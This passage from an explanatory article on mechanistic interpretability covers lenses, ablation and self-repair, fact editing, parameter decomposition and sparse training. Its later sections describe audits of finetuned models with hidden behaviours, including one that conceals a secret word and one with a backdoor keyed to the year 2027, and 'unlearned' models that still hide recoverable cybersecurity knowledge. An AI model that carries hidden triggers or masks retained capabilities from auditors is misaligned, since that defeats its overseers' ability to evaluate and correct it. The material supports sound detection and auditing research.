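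The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token, the task that suits the logit lens best, and also at recovering the five tokens after that, where the J-lens should have had an advantage. Calculating J_ℓ from 150 text sequences instead of 30 hardly changed the result. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence helped much more, improving the correct token's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens was still far ahead. This agrees with Ayonrinde and Lindsey's finding that a few noisy positions can spoil the average. Their improved lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings.

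GPT-2 is also an unusual test case. The logit lens works better on it than on many other models, which suggests that its layers already use much the same directions as its output. The failed replication therefore counts against the J-lens as a general tool, but it doesn't contradict the claim that layers share a basis. Shone and Dunlap's example of the "John" neuron comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which is much larger and newer than either GPT-2 model.

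### Evidence that representations drift

Shone and Dunlap were responding to several studies in which representations seemed to change between layers. In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave poor readings in several model families. Their tuned lens, which uses a separately trained correction for each layer, predicted the model's output better. A correction trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers but was less accurate on more distant ones.

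In 2025, Tim Lawson and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on the residual streams of all layers. For a given token, a learned feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer could differ between tokens. If the residual stream had carried a concept forward in the same direction, the same feature should have stayed active from layer to layer.

Neither result shows directly that a concept changes direction, because the contents of the stream change too. At the word "is" in "The capital of France is", an early layer might represent mainly the verb, a middle layer France, and a late layer the answer "Paris". A lens fitted to the early layer would then do badly on the late one even if each concept always had the same direction. Later layers may also erase a feature, or add so much else that normalization shrinks it below the autoencoder's threshold.

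Moving a neuron's output avoids this problem by testing one vector at a time. But it tests only what MLP neurons write, and the finding covers most layers but not all. Directions could still change near the input and output, where the J-lens also works poorly, or in what attention heads write. In the middle of the model, a shared basis would make it easy for several layers to build up a feature together, since each could add to the same direction without translation. A researcher could then look for the parts of such a feature by grouping neurons from different layers according to what they write, without first training a cross-layer model.

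## Studying a model one component at a time

If each component had one function and no function needed several components, a researcher could understand a model by describing every component once and then looking up the ones involved in a given behaviour. Removing a component would remove exactly one function. Tigges and colleagues hope for something close to this when they recommend neurons over learned features. They prefer neurons because neurons let researchers study the model itself instead of a trained substitute.

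When a component has several functions, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-width head does, its entry in the inventory is incomplete, and removing it also disrupts functions the developer wanted to keep. The developer could notice this damage by testing the model on enough text. A function that several components share is easier to overlook, because removing any one component may change nothing.

### Two heads that can each supply the answer

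Suppose head A copies the right answer to the end of the prompt, which puts that answer 4 points ahead of the best alternative. Head B, in a later layer, does the same only if the residual stream doesn't already favour that answer.

| Heads removed | Added by A | Added by B | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

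Someone who ablated one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the model can't answer without at least one of them.

Heads that work in a chain cause the opposite error. In the simplest form of induction, the model needs both a previous-token head and an induction head. If the two together contribute 4 points, removing either one loses all 4, so the losses from separate ablations add up to 8. Averaging each head's effect over both orders of removal would give each head 2 points, whether the heads can substitute for each other or depend on each other. The total is correct, but the scores no longer show which arrangement the model uses.

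Removing heads in pairs would show when one head can substitute for another. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, but the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form more than 100 billion pairs. Some functions also have more than two substitutes, so removing pairs is not always enough.

### How much models repair themselves

When later parts of a model make up for an ablation, researchers call it self-repair. They first saw it in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over from the ablated name movers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it on ordinary text by comparing two quantities. One is the change in the correct token's score when a head is ablated, Δlogit. The other is the change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE, meaning the part of the score that comes straight from the head's own output:

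self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head directly adds 2 points to the score and ablation removes them, the change in direct effect (ΔDE) is −2. If the score falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up for the other 1.5 points.

The study ablated the heads in Pythia-1B one at a time across a million tokens, replacing each head's output with that head's output on other text. To avoid measuring noise, it averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. For many heads in later layers, the model partly repaired the loss, and models of other sizes and families behaved similarly. The measure is less informative for early heads, which mostly affect the output through other components and so have little direct effect to repair.

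Some of the repair comes from the final normalization and requires no change in any other component. Suppose the last residual stream vector extends 4 units in the direction of the right answer and 3 in other directions, for a total length of 5. Normalization divides by that length, leaving 4/5, or 0.8, in the answer's direction. If we ablate a head that wrote 2 of the 4 units, the vector shrinks to a length of about 3.6, so normalization leaves about 0.55 in the answer's direction, rather than the 0.4 it would leave if the length were still 5.

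Another cause of self-repair is copy suppression. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall and colleagues compared what each later head contributed to the name task before and after ablating the three name movers. Two heads that normally push down the correct name accounted for 39% of the self-repair. With the name movers gone, the stream pointed less strongly to that name, so these heads suppressed it less.

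A head can be the only one that copies a name and still look unimportant when ablated, because normalization and the suppressing heads compensate for its absence. A weak ablation effect therefore doesn't prove that several heads share the function. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can hold the later components at their original activations during the ablation, then let them change a few at a time.

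Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2023 that models trained without dropout also repair themselves. Dropout randomly switches off activations during training, so it would be an obvious reason for models to learn such robustness.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers often try to confirm that they have located a fact by editing the model there. If changing some weights makes the model move the Space Needle to Paris, those weights seem to be where it stored the fact. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They located facts with causal tracing, which works as follows:

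1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations.
2. Run it again with noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run with the original activations restored at one layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

They then edited the MLP weights at different layers to make the model give a new answer. The tracing result for a layer was almost no help in predicting how well an edit there would work. The choice of layer was a much better predictor.

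The residual stream is a likely explanation. Tracing finds the layers where restoring information about the Space Needle is enough to recover the answer. An edit only has to write "Paris" into the stream strongly enough before later components read it, and several layers can do that. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary or that it was the best place to edit.

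A recent example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by writing a program that changed some of its MLP output weights. Many commentators took this as a sign that Astra could understand and rewrite weights directly. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, written with three colleagues, showed that the edit was a form of steering. Astra had noticed that the small model tended to get stuck in loops, and it used short artificial texts with and without repetition to find a direction for looping. To see how a change in weights can steer, add a matrix d sᵀ to the output weights W. For neuron activations a, the block then writes

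(W + d sᵀ) a = W a + (s · a) d

The second term pushes the stream along the fixed direction d by an amount that depends on the activations. The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the edited weights caused the looping.

Later work suggests that localization can still help if it identifies the right step. In 2024, Phillip Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which components to edit. Edits to the MLP layers that retrieve facts about a subject held up better under rewording and attempts to retrain the model to give the old answer than edits to components chosen by their effect on the output.

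Shone and Dunlap found that deleting a fact is harder than overriding it, because deletion usually requires switching off many neurons. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work, it took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. The probability of the right answer fell gradually as they switched off more neurons. When they switched off neurons for the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez, which still fits the remaining clues about a famous Latin American writer.

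### Detecting, steering and auditing with neurons

In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap asked whether neurons are useful in practice, even if their descriptions are incomplete. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the text that activates them, their automated descriptions and the words they promote according to the J-lens. The method therefore needed no new training or labelled examples.

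The neurons roughly matched trained methods at steering. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, though they generally beat keyword and similarity searches. The classifiers may do better because a neuron's activity reflects several related things, and a classifier can combine many neurons to isolate one. A trained classifier is therefore the better choice for monitoring when a developer has good labels, but neurons are a reasonable starting point for a new kind of text that nobody has labelled.

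The third test was to find out what finetuning had changed. According to 新智元, it used 68 small add-ons that alter a model's behaviour, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. Some taught the model false facts, and others taught it to hint at a secret word without ever admitting what the word was. Without knowing how each model had been trained, Claude Opus 5.5 audited the 58 models with a hidden behaviour three times with each set of tools, making 174 audits per set.

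| Tools available to the auditor | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| The same, plus steering along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| The same, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

One model had learned to mention Israeli food only when the year was 2027. The auditor's prompts never mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor identified it all three times using the neuron readings. According to Shone and Dunlap, this works because finetuning reuses neurons that already had a function after pretraining. A description of the neuron in the original model can therefore help explain what changed.

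The gain from 61% to 75% is the best estimate of what neurons added here. But Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers using the training descriptions, which real audits don't have. The comparison also didn't include a dictionary of learned features, so it doesn't show that neurons are better than learned features.

Models like these may also be unusually easy to audit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding that difference to the activations made the model write text resembling its finetuning data, with no need to look at single neurons. Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data removed most of the trace, so auditing models trained on such mixtures would be a harder test.

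### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine unlearning, training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They studied 23 models trained to forget material related to WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Some of these models scored close to 25% when asked to choose A, B, C or D, which is no better than guessing. But when they compared the probabilities of the written answers instead of the letters, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

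新智元 describes two ways the training hid these answers. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the computation. For two of the unlearning methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions where the correct answer ranked first, from 32–47% to 72–84%. In other models, the answer seemed to form midway through the layers and disappear near the output. In these models, training had strengthened neurons that are active on all text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

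In a few models, returning several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state was enough to restore some of the hidden answers. This is consistent with the finding that deleting one fact requires intervening on many neurons, because a few neurons can block an answer that many others support. Finding those few neurons explains the model's new behaviour but gives little evidence of where the model stores the knowledge.

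In earlier work from 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger finetuned models on some of the facts they had supposedly unlearned, then tested them on other such facts that couldn't be worked out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. A low test score is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost the knowledge, especially when testers can't examine its internals.

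### Searching for subspaces

When a variable isn't confined to one component, a researcher can search for a direction or a larger subspace that carries it. Distributed alignment search trains on pairs of inputs that differ in one variable, such as whether the repeated name comes first or second in a sentence. It adjusts a direction until copying the activation along it from one input to the other changes the model's answer as expected. The direction can involve any number of neurons.

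But such a search can find a direction that works without being part of the model's normal computation. Researchers demonstrated this in 2023 with a network of three neurons. The input x is either 1 or −1, and the network should output x. Neurons 1 and 2 both equal x, while neuron 3 is always zero. The output is

n1 + 0 × n2 + 2 × n3

so the network uses neuron 1, ignores neuron 2 and has an unused connection from neuron 3. The table shows what happens when we take the input 1 and copy in activations from the input −1.

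| Copied from the run on −1 | n1 | n2 | n3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Neurons 2 and 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between neurons 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, neuron 2 differs between the inputs, and neuron 3 affects the output. The copy changes neuron 3 to −1, a value it never has on a real input. The output is exactly what the experimenter hoped for, although neuron 1 alone determines the output in the normal network.

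The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small's name task. They searched the neurons of an MLP block for a direction representing the position of the repeated name. The block lies between two important groups of heads but isn't part of the known circuit. Copying activations along the direction they found reduced the correct name's lead by about 1.3 points, whereas copying all of the block's activations increased it by about 0.4. They even found directions that worked in MLP blocks with random weights. They got better results by searching at a location in the residual stream that all the relevant information passes through. The direction they found there closely matched the difference between the average activations for the two name orders.

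The comparison with the whole component is a useful check, but Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that networks can spread a variable over directions in ways that look illusory by this definition even when the explanation is sound. They also attributed some of the examples to how the directions had been trained and tested. The dispute is about what researchers can conclude from a successful intervention about how the network handles ordinary inputs, and examining the activations on those inputs can help resolve it.

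A direction can have several effects, just as a component can have several functions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that makes a language model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. If directions simply stood for concepts, a longer vector should mean more of the same concept, and a sum should mean both concepts at once. Testing a direction at one strength therefore isn't enough to establish its meaning. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the experiments don't show how often the model's own directions behave this way.

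Some information may need a unit with more structure than a direction. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" by adding one vector for each word, it would represent "dogs chase cats" the same way. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested an alternative in which the model combines each word, or filler f_i, with a vector for its role r_i, such as subject or object:

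E = W (Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other, so "cats as subject" gets a different pattern from "cats as object". The researchers trained the fillers, the roles, W and b to reproduce a network's vectors. When they replaced the original vectors with these approximations, the network's behaviour changed little. They found such structure in seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

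They could also edit one part of the structure. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The approximation even worked for words in roles they had never filled in its training data. This unit does not depend on which neurons or coordinates hold the information, but the researcher has to propose the roles in advance. It also describes the result of the computation without showing which components produced it.

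### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a model's weights instead of its activations. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the idea in January 2025. They looked for components that add up to the original weights, are individually simple, and are needed only a few at a time. A component could include weights from several neurons or several layers.

Suppose the stream contains two quantities, p and q, and one neuron receives p + q while another receives p − q. Each neuron responds to both quantities, but the weights can be split into one component that sends p to both neurons and another that sends q to the first neuron and −q to the second. Deleting either neuron damages what the model does with both p and q, whereas deleting the second component removes only q.

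A later version from 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition, finds such components by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each part reads from one direction, v_c, and writes to another, u_c. A separate small network estimates how important each part is for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. It also penalizes high importance, so that as many parts as possible have an importance near zero.

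The random numbers keep us from overlooking parts whose effects cancel out. If one part adds 5 to a value and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so someone using a simpler method might conclude that both are unimportant. Scaling them by different random amounts stops them from canceling and shows that they matter. The same procedure also protects against the error in the two-head example, because it removes unimportant parts in many combinations instead of one at a time.

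The parts must add up to the original weights, so this approach avoids the large unexplained remainder that sparse autoencoders usually leave. But it requires a lot of training, and the first tests used small artificial models in which the researchers already knew the right answer. By 2026, Goodfire was using a method called VPD on language models, and Linsefors cites its results as evidence against superposition among MLP neurons. Even if there are few parts, they may not match neurons one to one, because each part could span several neurons. People also have to interpret the parts, and different penalties could divide the same weights differently.

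### Training models to have readable parts

All of these methods try to find units in a model that somebody trained for other purposes. Developers could instead train a model so that its components are easier to read. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried this with a new nonlinearity for MLP neurons, the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x)_i = x_i e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

It lets a neuron with a much higher input than the others through and shrinks inputs of similar size. Four neurons with inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1 produce about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If the inputs are all 2, each neuron produces 0.5. A feature spread evenly over many neurons therefore loses most of its strength, which also pushes training towards putting it in a single neuron.

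The researchers tested models with up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters. Evaluators, who seem to have been three of the researchers, looked at about 20 passages for each of 600 neurons. Half the neurons came from ordinary models and half from SoLU models, and the evaluators didn't know which kind of model each neuron came from. They could quickly form a clear hypothesis for 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons.

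SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one that was 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalization step after it restored nearly all the performance, but may have done so by bringing superposition back. When no neuron is strongly active, the normalization scales the small activations back up, so a feature spread over many neurons can still affect later layers. Some features may therefore be harder to find than before, even though the neurons are easier to read. The evaluation couldn't detect this because it covered only what each neuron responds to most.

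In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person can follow one by one. The constraint also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, meaning that it favours particular axes, because rotating the stream would turn a matrix of mostly zeros into one with few zeros. Single coordinates of the stream in these models often have a clear meaning.

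One circuit chooses the right quotation mark to close a string in Python code. An early MLP block has one neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The researchers checked circuits like this by replacing the activation of each component outside the circuit with its average. Across their test tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss.

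Sparse training is much less efficient than using SoLU. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with similar abilities. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still difficult. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned connections that translate between their activations. In early tests, they could change a readable part of the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one, which might allow developers to study particular behaviours without training a whole model from scratch.
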